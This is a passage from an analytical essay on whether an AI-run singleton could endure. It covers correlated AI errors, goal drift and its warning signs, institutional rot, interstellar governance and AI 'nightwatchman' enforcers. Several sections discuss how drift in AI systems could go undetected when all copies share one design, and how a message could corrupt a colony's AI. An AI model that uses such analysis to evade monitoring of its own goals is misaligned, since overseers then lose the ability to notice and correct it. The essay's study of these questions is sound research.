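*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested programs that different people had written separately to do the same job. Each program was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) raises the possibility that the programmers made the same mistakes partly because they all worked from the same specification. A singleton's AI systems would all work from the same founding goals, so they might share mistakes for the same reason.

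Today's AI models share many errors even when different companies build them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from three companies to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges is *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

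*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Here *ρ* was 0.56, so the three models were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Even a million judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1.8.

More capable models may be worse in this respect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched.

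Giving copies of one model more time to think doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one mathematics test, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. But the models also made fewer mistakes, so voting remained about as useful overall.

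Unanimity also doesn't prove that an answer is right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes four science questions out of 198 on which every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer, each time because the models shared a convention or rule of thumb.

These experiments measured factual mistakes and answer quality, not changes in goals. But an argument that corrupted one copy's goals would probably corrupt the others' too, so giving copies different information helps only if some of them avoid the argument or see through it.

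A singleton could use a wider range of model designs. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to a group of six leading ones raised the number of independent judges the group was equivalent to from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the best three models, so adding variety can mean including less accurate judges.

### Old goals in new situations

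Even a goal that never changes needs interpreting. Suppose the founders wrote that every person has one vote, and a thousand years later a woman makes 1,000 copies of her mind. The rule doesn't settle whether she and her copies have one vote between them or 1,001, and the founders may never have considered the question.

Asking the preserved founders would help if they all gave the same answer no matter how the situation was explained. If six said one vote and four said 1,001, the majority could still decide, but it would be making a new rule more than finding an existing one. The founders could agree in advance to accept such rulings. That would keep the government predictable, but a long series of rulings could change it in ways none of them had intended.

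New technology can also make the founders' goals conflict with one another. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a hypothetical institution whose goals are to stay in power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone. If a new way of communicating led the people to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of these goals.

Such conflicts make drift hard to recognize. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several warning signs, such as an AI endorsing something its less informed copies strongly oppose, or having thoughts that show doubt about the founding principles. But an AI that had learned something important might show the same signs. For example, if a copy that has studied animal minds for a century wants to ban farming and the original objects, the original may be objecting out of loyalty to the founding principles or just because it knows less.

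### The price of avoiding doubt

A very cautious institution could avoid the problem by keeping its AI systems away from anything that might make them doubt their goals. It would have to accept worse answers to any questions it couldn't consider safely. In an extreme case, it could stop all philosophy. It could also stop technological and social change, so that new situations rarely arose.

Banning philosophy might not be enough. Suppose the singleton's goal is to make people happy, and an engineer AI proposes a drug that doubles every measure of happiness. If the drug leaves people numb, and every copy has the same mistaken idea of how to measure happiness, the goal will fail without anyone questioning it. A filter for moral arguments would let the proposal through because it looks like medicine.

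A ban on new technology would be safer, but it could mean giving up an enormous amount. A singleton that froze its technology before it could leave Earth would never use more than a billionth of the sun's energy, and it would last no longer than Earth stays habitable. It might lose very little if its values were satiable, but it would give up almost everything it wanted if they were linear.

Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they don't claim to have found every way goals could change. They are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they also think it more likely than not that a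 society could be stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These estimates don't address whether anyone will choose to create such a society.

They mention one way their argument could fail for institutions that allow continued reflection. If careful reflection eventually led everyone to the same values, a founder could preserve different ones only by forbidding that reflection.

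### "God Hates Singletons"

Wolf Tivy is much more pessimistic. In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, he argues that no agent powerful enough to rule the world could keep its values or its unity, because its concepts would become outdated, its parts would turn against one another, and it is mathematically impossible for any mind to fully predict itself.

His argument about concepts is the most convincing. He gives the example of the idea of liberty in America, which seemed clear in the eighteenth century but became ambiguous, partly because it succeeded and changed the country. AI might make the idea of a human person ambiguous in the same way. Such ambiguity is a serious problem for a singleton with complicated goals in a fast-changing world, but less serious for one that only wants to prevent the use of a certain weapon, or one that is willing to stop the world from changing.

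Tivy also expects a singleton's departments to fight. Armies, intelligence agencies and cities have their own practical interests, he writes, even when they agree about ultimate values. But Dai's argument about companies applies to governments too. An AI department that wanted only what the singleton wanted would hand over its budget whenever another department could use it better. The two might still disagree about which could use it better, or coordinate badly, as Hanson warned. That could waste a lot, but it wouldn't start a war if both accepted the same way of settling disputes.

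The departments could acquire separate goals if their work changed them. An AI that had guarded power stations for a century might come to care about them for their own sake. Tivy's prediction of civil war therefore depends heavily on whether resets and supervision can prevent such drift, so it isn't an independent reason to think they can't.

The Palladium essay's mathematical argument relies on results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems. One of them shows that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An AI that refused to build a successor without proof that the successor's reasoning was sound could therefore be unable to build one if both reasoned within the same system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent many years looking for designs with provably stable goals, an effort Tivy considers a failure.

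These theorems rule out one kind of certainty, but a singleton could accept a very low risk. It could test a successor for 1,000 years, or never build one. The theorems also allow proofs about particular programs, such as the proofs that the seL4 kernel keeps the parts of a computer system isolated.

Even a low annual risk matters over a long enough period. The LessWrong post *Until the stars burn out* calculates that an arrangement with a one in a million chance of ending each year lasts about a million years on average. The lack of a proof might therefore be important to someone who wants to keep values fixed for the next trillion years, but hardly at all to someone who would be happy with 10,000 years.

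Tivy's best historical evidence is that nothing so far has kept its values very stable, except for values that came directly from the need to survive and reproduce. But nobody could reset a past emperor to his state on coronation day, or ask him 1,000 years later what he had meant. History is therefore good evidence against stability without these tools, but much weaker evidence about what they could achieve.

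### Drift without a break-up

Even if Tivy is right that values can't last, a singleton might. Suppose that in any century, its goals have a 1% chance of changing and its sole control has a 0.01% chance of ending. It would last a million years on average, and its goals would change about 100 times over that period. The founders would have failed almost completely to preserve their goals, but the world would have been under a singleton the whole time. In the terms used earlier, only the 0.01% counts towards *x*.

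Not every change in what a singleton does is drift. Founders who wanted democracy might protect it against everything except the voters, who could change the government's aims as often as they liked. A singleton could also change its methods while keeping its goals. *Until the stars burn out* describes an AI devoted to making paperclips that first uses programs that suffer, then switches to happy ones because they are more efficient. This change would be enormous for the programs, but the AI's goal would still be to make paperclips.

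Goal drift could end a singleton if it led the ruler to give up power, as moral reflection also might, or if it affected only some of the armed AI systems. If half of these systems adopted new goals while the other half stayed loyal, the world might soon have two powers again, but if they all changed in the same way at once, nobody would be left to fight them.

The shared errors that make voting unreliable could therefore help hold a singleton together. A ruler who used one AI design everywhere might lose the founders' goals without any system flagging the change. Using many designs would make drift easier to notice but civil war more likely.

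## Would a ruler without competitors decay?

A singleton could keep its goals for thousands of years and still get worse at pursuing them. Robin Hanson calls this decline rot in *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias). He points out that life on Earth as a whole keeps accumulating innovations, although individual organisms age and most species die out. Similarly, an industry with many companies keeps improving, although each company tends to grow more slowly as it gets older. In both cases newcomers replace the parts that have worn out. A world government would have nobody to replace it, and Hanson worries that the whole world might rot along with it.

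### How software rots

Hanson, a former software engineer, thinks we understand rot best in software. In *Rot*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, his podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he explains that engineers try to build large programs from parts that depend on one another as little as possible. But new customer demands and new computers usually require matching changes in several parts, and after that, anyone who changes one of those parts has to change the others too. These dependencies form even if the computer stores every bit perfectly, so the error correction that could protect a singleton's goals wouldn't prevent them.

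Suppose that each change forces an average of *k* further changes elsewhere, and that each of those forces *k* more. The average total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

An improvement takes 2 changes if *k* is 0.5, 10 if *k* is 0.9, and 100 if *k* is 0.99. A program can therefore seem healthy for years and then quickly become almost impossible to improve.

Engineers can reduce *k* for a while by refactoring a program, which means simplifying its structure, but they eventually throw away nearly all large programs and start again. Hanson thinks legal systems rot in much the same way. The emperor Justinian in effect refactored Roman law when he had it restructured and simplified. In the United States, according to Hanson, most people could go to court without a lawyer 150 years ago, but the law is now too complicated for that.

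This evidence is very relevant because an AI-run government would consist largely of software. But AI would make the problem easier to fix. A singleton with billions of AI workers could rewrite its tax system every few years and compare the old and new versions by running them side by side. Rewriting an army's software would be riskier, because the army must never stop working. When Callard asked why changes have to make the parts of a program so dependent on one another, Hanson said he didn't have a good answer, so it's hard to know whether much better programmers could avoid this dependence.

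Some software hardly rots. Programs for matrix arithmetic still work after decades because the mathematics they rely on hasn't changed. A singleton with one narrow job, such as enforcing a ban on a certain weapon, might also last well, though it would have to adapt as weapons changed.

### Companies, industries and empires

Companies are weaker evidence that a singleton would collapse. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies and found that their chance of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on age. Half of them disappeared within about a decade. Hanson cites this result, and relies on other research for his claim that old companies grow more slowly. The averages could hide some ageing, because weak companies tend to disappear early and leave stronger ones behind. But 45% of the disappearances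 were mergers and acquisitions, which could not happen to a singleton, and 8% were bankruptcies and liquidations.

Hanson's evidence from industries is closer to the case of a world government. He reports that innovation falls greatly when very few companies dominate an industry, and that strict, globally coordinated regulation made nuclear power much more expensive. A singleton could impose one rule everywhere, so no country could show what a different rule would have achieved. Faster AI regulators wouldn't necessarily help, since they might enforce an overcautious rule more thoroughly. However, nuclear power stations still run, so this is evidence that a singleton would stagnate, not that it would fall.

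Empires seem to become more fragile with age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) analysed hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes, all of which could affect a state without enemies. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether it collapses.

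This is a problem for MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity, which requires the risk of collapse to fall as a regime ages. But the evidence isn't decisive. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) mentions an earlier study of 42 empires that found no effect of age. It also explains that the "end" of a state could mean anything from a new ruling elite, which wouldn't end a singleton, to the loss of government, written records and much of the population.

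The most worrying comparison may be with armies that haven't fought for a long time. Hanson says they often do badly when a war comes, and that nobody notices the decline before then. A singleton's security forces might go for centuries without meeting a serious enemy. AI would make it easy to run realistic drills every day, with some AI systems playing rebels. These drills would keep the forces from losing skills they already had, but would prepare them only for attacks that somebody had thought of.

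### The dangers of good government

A singleton could also be very well run and still be headed for disaster. Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance* judges government by three criteria:

- **Preference** is how much people like having more government, other things being equal.
- **Effectiveness** is how well government solves the problems it takes on, compared with competition.
- **Adaptiveness** is how well the resulting society survives and spreads, in the biological sense.

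Hanson thinks governments used to be too incompetent to run most of life, which left room for different ways of living to compete. That competition weeded out harmful customs. More effective government would let societies manage with much less competition, so their cultures could drift further into dysfunction. It could also help a society that chose adaptive goals to reverse the drift. He therefore expects the gap between the most and least adaptive societies to widen. In the long run the successful ones would spread, though the transition might be painful.

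That reassurance doesn't apply to a singleton, because there would be only one society. Suppose each government has a 30% chance of using its new powers for goals that slowly ruin its people. The chance that ten independent countries all do so is about 1 in 170,000, compared with 30% for a singleton.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says a world government of any existing type probably wouldn't last long. He is more worried about futarchy, his own proposal, in which people choose goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy told to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep its residents happy might prevent any rival from arising while its happy population shrank towards extinction. A government run by capable AI could do the same without betting markets, and it might outlast the population if its power didn't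 depend on people.

Hanson's *Why Excess Regulation?* (2026) describes the world as many connected systems, such as companies, nations and cultures, which differ in how fast they find and adopt better alternatives. If they all influenced one another equally, the fast ones would tend to pull the slow ones along. A singleton could overrule all the others, so if it adapted slowly, it might hold them back.

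### What markets and elections correct

In the August 2026 paper *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are much more optimistic about existing institutions. They argue that markets and democracy are still the best way to govern a far future with transformative AI and space settlement. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who correctly saw some of the harmful trends of early industrialization but failed to predict how liberal societies would respond to them.

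Markets correct mistakes about what to produce. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. Companies that stop innovating lose customers to competitors that keep innovating. AI might process economic information well enough to replace prices, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that it could obtain that information. People often can't say how much they want something until they have to choose, and some preferences may not exist before the choice. This is a good argument against central planning today, but an AI that had watched someone for 50 years might predict that person's choices very well.

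Their other argument would hold even if the planner knew everything. Under ideal conditions, a competitive market reaches a result in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, so even a perfect planner could only match it. Real markets don't meet those conditions, because of problems such as pollution and monopoly. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to reduce many of these problems by making it cheaper to strike deals and detect fraud. They also doubt that whoever first claims resources in space would dominate forever, since Standard Oil and U.S. Steel both lost their dominance. But Standard Oil lost its dominance partly because a government broke it up, and nobody would have the power to do that to a singleton.

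Elections correct mistakes by rulers. Voters who see that things are going badly can remove the government without bloodshed, even if they don't know which policy is best. A democracy can also change its own rules, including the way it votes. Goldstein and Salib think correcting mistakes will matter more in the far future, when policies will be more uncertain and a dictator might live for thousands of years. They are less confident that elections will remain useful for pooling voters' knowledge, because technology should make individual predictions much more accurate.

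Democracy also gives leaders a reason to spend money on things that benefit everyone. Suppose a leader governs 100 people and has a budget of 1,000, which could pay for roads and research worth 20 to each person. If staying in power takes 51 supporters, bribing them would give each only 19.6, so the roads and research are a better way to keep them loyal. If it takes only ten, the leader can give each of them 100 and ignore everyone else. Loyal AI police and officials could reduce the number of supporters needed to zero. In an interview with Forethought, Goldstein and Salib discussed how AI could make autocracy more competitive by removing the need for human supporters.

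AI voters could also undermine elections. If every AI had a vote and anyone could make copies that shared their opinions, whoever bought the most computing power would win. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AIs that only do what a particular person wants, and capping other AIs' total share of the vote. Constitutions would probably need to protect these rules from repeal by ordinary majorities.

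In the settled universe they imagine, many planets largely govern themselves but also belong to federations, which have weaker rules the more territory they cover. A mistake at the top would then do less harm, and a planet could learn from its neighbours' experiments. Whether this would be a singleton depends on whether the widest federation could overrule a planet that defied it.

Under a democratic singleton, people couldn't leave for a country they preferred, as the Cato Institute points out. Voters would also have no foreign countries for comparison, so they might miss a slow decline. If public services got 0.5% worse each year, they would lose only 2% of their quality during a four-year term, but 39% over a century.

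Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from AGI in a liberal democracy to a dominant institution, because separated powers and regular elections exist to prevent one. They doubt that groups with different values would choose a permanent bargain enforced by AI when they can already make commitments through contracts and laws. But these wouldn't reassure a country that fears its rival's growing power, because no court could overrule the rival.

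### Competition inside a singleton

A singleton could try to get the benefits of competition without having outside rivals. One participant in *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online discussion, imagines a coordinating body above many smaller states that compete fiercely, though hopefully only in economics, culture and sport. Hanson also notes that governments already use internal competition. He usually advises setting simple rules and then leaving the competitors alone, as a sports league does with its teams.

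Competition among a singleton's provinces can offset decay only if the ruler allows real differences between them. Suppose there are 100 provinces, and every ten years decay makes their administrations 1% worse on average, with a standard deviation of 2%. The best province will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so it will have improved by about 4%. If every other province then copies it, the whole world improves by that much. But if all the provinces use the same AI and the standard deviation is only 0.2%, even the best one will have got 0.5% worse.

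Somebody also has to decide which province did best. A company that makes bad products loses customers whether or not anyone measures their quality, but a province would only need to impress the judges. One commenter on the discussion points out that Soviet planners never got the number of goods on paper to match the number that existed. AI inspectors would be harder to fool, but the province would also have AI to help it deceive them.

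The ruler itself would still have no competitors. It could let rival teams of AI systems compete for the right to govern, with voters choosing between them, but it would need enforcers to make sure the losers handed over control. If the enforcers decayed too, no outsider could replace them.

A singleton might restore old software to protect its goals. This would also remove 1,000 years of tangled changes, but it would lose every useful adaptation made in that time. It might be better to restore an AI from before it specialized and retrain it for the present world. Hanson compares rotting software to human brains, which know more as they age but find it harder to learn new things. A singleton could keep a supply of young minds indefinitely, but it would have to give them real authority over the old ones.

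### Decay without a rival

Even severe decay might not bring a singleton down. A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that many organizations fail because of invaders or competitors, which a global government wouldn't have. Hanson's own example of government agencies supports this. Agencies may slowly get worse at their jobs, but they rarely close, because it's hard to prove how badly they perform and no competitor can take their place.

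A participant in *A Brief Chat on World Government* replied that there is a limit to how incompetent a government can be without destroying itself. The participant expects governments without competition to decline to that limit, where two crises at once would destroy them. Decay could therefore greatly shorten a singleton's life even without an outside enemy. Suppose there are three kinds of crisis, each with an independent 10% chance of happening in any decade. A competent singleton that falls only when all three happen in the same decade would last 10,000 years on average, while a decayed one that falls when at least two do would last about 360.

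Decay could also create enemies inside the singleton. In the same discussion, one participant suspects that the United States would eventually dissolve if it had no contact with other countries, because each state would gain less from staying in the union and might try to grab more for itself. A commenter thinks little would change, because the country's stability comes from its internal politics. There is no good test of either view, since every large country so far has had neighbours.

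### Stagnation, fracture and replacement

People who predict that a world government would decay may mean that it would stagnate but stay in power, split into several independent powers, or collapse and be replaced by another singleton. The table uses the two-state chain from earlier, with invented numbers, to show how much these differences matter.

| What rot leads to | Average length of a singleton | Average gap before the next one | Share of time under a singleton |
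| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stagnation without collapse | 100,000 years | 1,000 years | 99% |
| Collapse and quick replacement | 360 years | 20 years | 95% |
| A split into lasting rival powers | 360 years | 5,000 years | 7% |

Only the split clearly counts against the claim that a singleton is an attractor. A stagnant singleton might be a terrible waste, but it would persist. In the conversation with Hanson, Callard wasn't convinced that stagnation would be bad, since people might enjoy peace and good books for a very long time. Hanson compared such a world to Shangri-La, a paradise that lasts until outsiders arrive. On Earth there would be no outsiders, and any aliens might be a billion years away.

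If a new singleton quickly replaced each one that collapsed, there would be both a high *x*, the chance that a singleton breaks up, and a high *r*, the chance that one forms again. Each new government could also start with simpler laws and cleaner software, so collapse might remove accumulated complexity, as rewriting a program can. But the founders of the old government would still lose it, and people could die in the collapse.

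History suggests that the fall of a large state can lead to either eventual reunification or lasting division. After the Han dynasty fell in 220, China was divided for most of the next 370 years, until the Sui dynasty reunited it. Western Europe never again had an empire as large as Rome's. Both regions had outside enemies, which a singleton would lack, so neither case shows what would happen to a decaying singleton.

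The design that best prevents decay might make a split more likely. Hanson asks whether keeping global governance very simple and modular, with few connections between its parts, would be enough to prevent decay. Provinces with their own factories, laws and AI systems would be easier to reform one at a time, and a failure in one would be less likely to spread. They could also survive alone much more easily if they decided to leave.

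## Could one authority hold together across interstellar distances?

A singleton on Earth could fly its army within a day to a province that tried to leave, but even its radio messages would take years to reach a colony around another star, because nothing travels faster than light.

### How long messages take

| Journey | One-way signal | Question and answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
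| Earth to Neptune | about 4 hours | about 8 hours |
| The sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
| One side of the Milky Way to the other | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |
| The Milky Way to the Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. By that standard, one government could easily run the solar system, but even the nearest star is about 17 times too far away. Nobody knows how quickly control weakens beyond three months.

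A distant capital could still issue general laws, but it couldn't manage a crisis. If a government at the centre of the Milky Way held a vote, ballots from the edge would take 50,000 years to arrive, and the result would take another 50,000 to travel back.

Inspection would be just as slow. Forethought imagines a trader on Earth and another in Andromeda who each promise to run the kinds of minds that the other values. From a distance, a computer running the promised minds probably looks the same as one running something else. Even if one trader found proof of cheating, the cheater would already have benefited for millions of years.

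Punishment would take even longer. If a colony 1,000 light-years away began to build an illegal army, the news would take 1,000 years to reach the capital, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light would take another 2,000 to arrive. The colony would have 3,000 years to prepare. Nautilus, a science magazine, compares such a government to police who turn up three weeks after a robbery. Closer neighbours could respond sooner, but they might prefer to strengthen their own defences and let someone else do the fighting.

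Assadi cites work by Toby Ord showing that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will end even slow contact between groups of galaxies. Gravity holds each group together, so contact between the Milky Way and Andromeda would remain possible. A ruler could then neither command galaxies outside its group nor be threatened by them.

### Copies instead of commands

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and his co-authors, argues that distance wouldn't prevent lock-in. According to the paper, a civilization that only wanted to outlive the sun could stay in a few neighbouring solar systems, with communication delays of a few years. One that wanted to spread much further could send out expeditions with the same stable goals, so that each would do what the centre would have ordered without waiting for instructions. Error correction could keep the stored goals identical.

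The expeditions would still learn different things and face different problems. Suppose again that the founders promised every person one vote. One colony might decide that a woman and her 1,000 copies share one vote, while another gives them 1,001. Within a solar system, a central interpreter could settle the question for everyone. *AGI and Lock-in* tends to favour this arrangement because separate interpreters might acquire slightly different values and come into conflict. For expeditions spread across the galaxy, the paper suggests that each carry the same preserved procedure for resolving such differences if they later meet.

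The procedure for resolving conflicting rulings would need more than a rule that the earlier one wins. If two colonies 100 light-years apart make their rulings 50 years apart, relativity implies that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first. The founders would have to specify whose clock to use, or have both colonies put the question to a preserved copy of the founders.

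Bostrom's definition doesn't settle whether such colonies form one singleton or many that agree. The best test seems to be what would happen if two colonies disagreed. If they can still reach each other and would both accept the fixed procedure, they are parts of one singleton, even though nobody gives orders. If they would fight, the world is multipolar, however similar their constitutions are. Once the expansion of the universe has separated them for good, each is at most a singleton in its own region.

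With enough colonies, even tiny risks of drift add up. If a singleton settles 100 billion star systems, and each has a one in a billion chance of ever abandoning the founders' goals, about 100 will abandon them. To have an even chance of losing none, the singleton would have to reduce the risk to about 1 in 144 billion per system. These 100 systems might not matter much unless they spread, in which case they could matter enormously.

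### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought's essay develops a proposal for preventing this from a supplement to a scenario called AI 2040. Every probe that left the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a state that only protects people and their property. The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over everyone in the colony. It would stop colonists from seizing other people's stars, building anything that could destroy the universe, or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Any probe leaving the colony would have to carry a copy of it. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

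This solves the problem of slow punishment, because the police are already there. It could also help the two traders, since each could ask the other's nightwatchman to check and enforce the deal. New rules would still spread no faster than light, but a colony could obey the old ones in the meantime. The nightwatchmen together would probably count as a singleton by Bostrom's definition, especially if they also collected taxes, as the essay suggests they might.

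The main technical danger is a flaw shared by every copy. As with a singleton's security systems on Earth, using several designs would make it much less likely that all of them failed, but more likely that at least one did. If each of ten independent designs has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is 9.6%. Variety is therefore safer if a failed colony harms only itself, but more dangerous if one failure could ruin all the colonies.

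The essay also acknowledges that a badly chosen code might become permanent, and that the surveillance could be extensive. It says its authors would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

### Hanson's race to the frontier

If nobody restrained the colonists, the fastest might take nearly everything. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands at an empty oasis uses the local resources to grow a colony, which later launches its own seeds.

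Suppose one group spends 100 years at each star and then flies 10 light-years to the next at half the speed of light. It advances 10 light-years every 120 years. A second group that stays only 50 years at each star advances the same distance every 70 years. After 10,000 years, the second group is about 600 light-years ahead and claims every new star at the frontier. If children tend to inherit their parents' habits, the frontier fills with people who leave as early as they can.

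A colony can launch only so early, because it needs time to build seeds and many seeds die on the way. Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive on average. Each colony then has *N*/*A* successors at the frontier. If *N*/*A* were above 1, some colonists could leave a little sooner or fly a little further. They would lose more seeds but still keep up their numbers, and their descendants would pull ahead to become the new frontier. This continues until *N*/*A* equals 1, so on average only one seed from each colony survives to settle a new oasis, however many it launches.

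Colonists at this frontier spend almost nothing on comfort or on the long-term future of the places they pass through. Those who fall behind mostly try to catch up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks.

The model relies on several assumptions:

- Colonists' values vary, and colonies are free to act on them.
- Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first to land keeps the oasis.
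- Technology no longer changes.
- The costs of defending an oasis are small enough to ignore.
- The race lasts long enough for selection to determine how colonists at the frontier behave.

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) gives at least a 5% chance that assumptions similar to its own will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. That is a modest claim, though people often cite the model as a prediction of what will happen without a singleton.

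The last assumption is the most doubtful. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations, while long-range probes would go through few. A fast strain of colonists that grows 1% more than the others in each generation would gain a 21,000-fold advantage after 1,000 generations, but only a 1% advantage after one. However, the long-range model that *Space races* defends wasn't optimized for speed, and competition might also change how long-range colonists behave.

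Wei Dai raised another objection in a mailing-list exchange, quoted in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998). He asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted they would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see.

A singleton that launched the first wave could remove the first two assumptions. If all the colonists had the same goals, there would be no faster strain for selection to favour. If they also followed rules about who owned which star, arriving first would bring no reward. Hanson accepts that colonization would be slow if a strong central government kept colonists' personalities nearly the same for a million years and they all wanted it to be slow.

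But the singleton would need to stop nearly every colony that tried to break its rules. A single colony that broke them and expanded faster than the others could start Hanson's process again, and no authority would be in place to enforce the rules at the stars it reached first.

### Are star systems easy to defend?

An escaped colony would be much less dangerous if it couldn't take stars that others already held. There are good reasons to expect defenders to have the advantage over attackers between stars, and even better reasons to expect it between galaxies.

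An invading fleet has to stop when it arrives. Millidge, quoted in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), explains that the attacker's home galaxy can supply the energy to launch the ships, but there may be nothing at the destination to help slow them down. They must therefore carry braking fuel, which takes more energy to launch. At speeds well below that of light, a ship travelling three times as fast as its own exhaust needs about 19 tonnes of braking fuel for every tonne that arrives. The defenders can use the output of a whole star without having to transport that energy.

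A laser beam doesn't need to slow down, and it gives no warning because the first light to reach the target is the attack itself. But 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, explains that nobody can steer a beam after firing it. An attacker in Andromeda sees a target in our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit. But if a free-floating habitat changed its speed by one metre per second, over those five million years it would drift nearly 160 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected, about 35 times Neptune's distance from the sun.

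Hanson likewise assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would take far more resources than the attacker could gain, but he allows that destroying one from a distance might take few. That could help a ruler who only wanted to eliminate a rival, though not one who wanted the rival's resources. For defence to dominate in the sense that matters for singletons, people must therefore be able to survive an attack as well as keep an invader out.

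Several things could make star systems easy to attack:

- A new colony might have only a few machines when a rival's probe arrived.
- One side might have much better technology, which would matter less once everyone had discovered nearly everything.
- A colony that listens for instructions from home might receive a message designed to corrupt its AI.
- Some weapons might destroy everything they reached.

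The most extreme example of the last is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a bubble of altered physics expands at the speed of light and destroys all the particles in its path. Forethought's essay cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a technologically mature civilization could trigger it. Stone, who has catalogued such dangers on LessWrong, notes that nearly all of them either spread by themselves or have unlimited range. Backup copies in other star systems would not protect against them. If any of these weapons is possible, independent star systems can't keep themselves safe by guarding their own borders, and the case for an enforcer in every colony becomes much stronger.

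### Who benefits from strong defences?

Suppose that capturing one unit of developed resources uses up *k* units of the attacker's own. A power with a share *s* of all resources can conquer everyone else only if

*s* ≥ *k*(1 − *s*), or *s* ≥ *k*/(1 + *k*).

If *k* is 1, a conqueror needs half of all resources. If *k* is 9, it needs 90%, and if *k* is 99, it needs 99%. Strong defences would therefore protect independent powers even from a would-be singleton much richer than all of them combined.

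The same calculation applies to rebellions against an existing singleton. If colonies with a share *f* of all resources break away together, the singleton can retake them only if its remaining share, 1 − *f*, is at least *kf*. With a *k* of 99, it can't retake a group that holds more than 1% of all resources. Distance would make rebellion easier still. If only 50 loyal star systems were close enough to help retake a rebel system of the same size, that system could hold out on its own.

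In the terms used earlier, defence dominance lowers *e*, the chance that a multipolar world becomes a singleton. It can raise *x*, the chance that a singleton breaks up, and it lowers *r*, the chance that one forms again.

Strong defences would help a singleton keep its territory if its own AI controlled them. Colonists who wanted to secede would first have to defeat an AI that had been in place since before their colony existed, and outsiders would find it very hard to rescue them. The outcome therefore depends mostly on who holds each star at the start.

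### Dividing up the stars

If nobody can take a star from its owner, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some stars, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill considers three ways to allocate the stars: finders keepers, an auction, or some principled procedure. The table gives an invented example with three powers. A has 70% of the world's capacity to launch probes, B has 60% of its wealth, and C has 60% of its people.

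| Method | A's share | B's share | C's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First arrival, in proportion to launches | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Auction, in proportion to wealth | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Equal share for each person | 10% | 30% | 60% |

First arrival favors whoever is ahead in the few years when settlement begins. The example understates how large this advantage could be, since A might win nearly every star if its probes were slightly faster. First arrival also encourages waste. A probe sent to Andromeda at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about 250,000 years before one sent at 90%, but would need almost five times as much energy. Both powers might spend the extra energy and still arrive at the same time. Forethought is unsure how much of the universe's resources such a race could use up.

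An auction would avoid the race, but it would give whoever was temporarily richest a permanent lead in power. Who receives the money also matters. If everyone on Earth got an equal share of the proceeds, C's people could use theirs to bid for more stars, while people with satiable values might sell their chance of a galaxy for a comfortable life at home.

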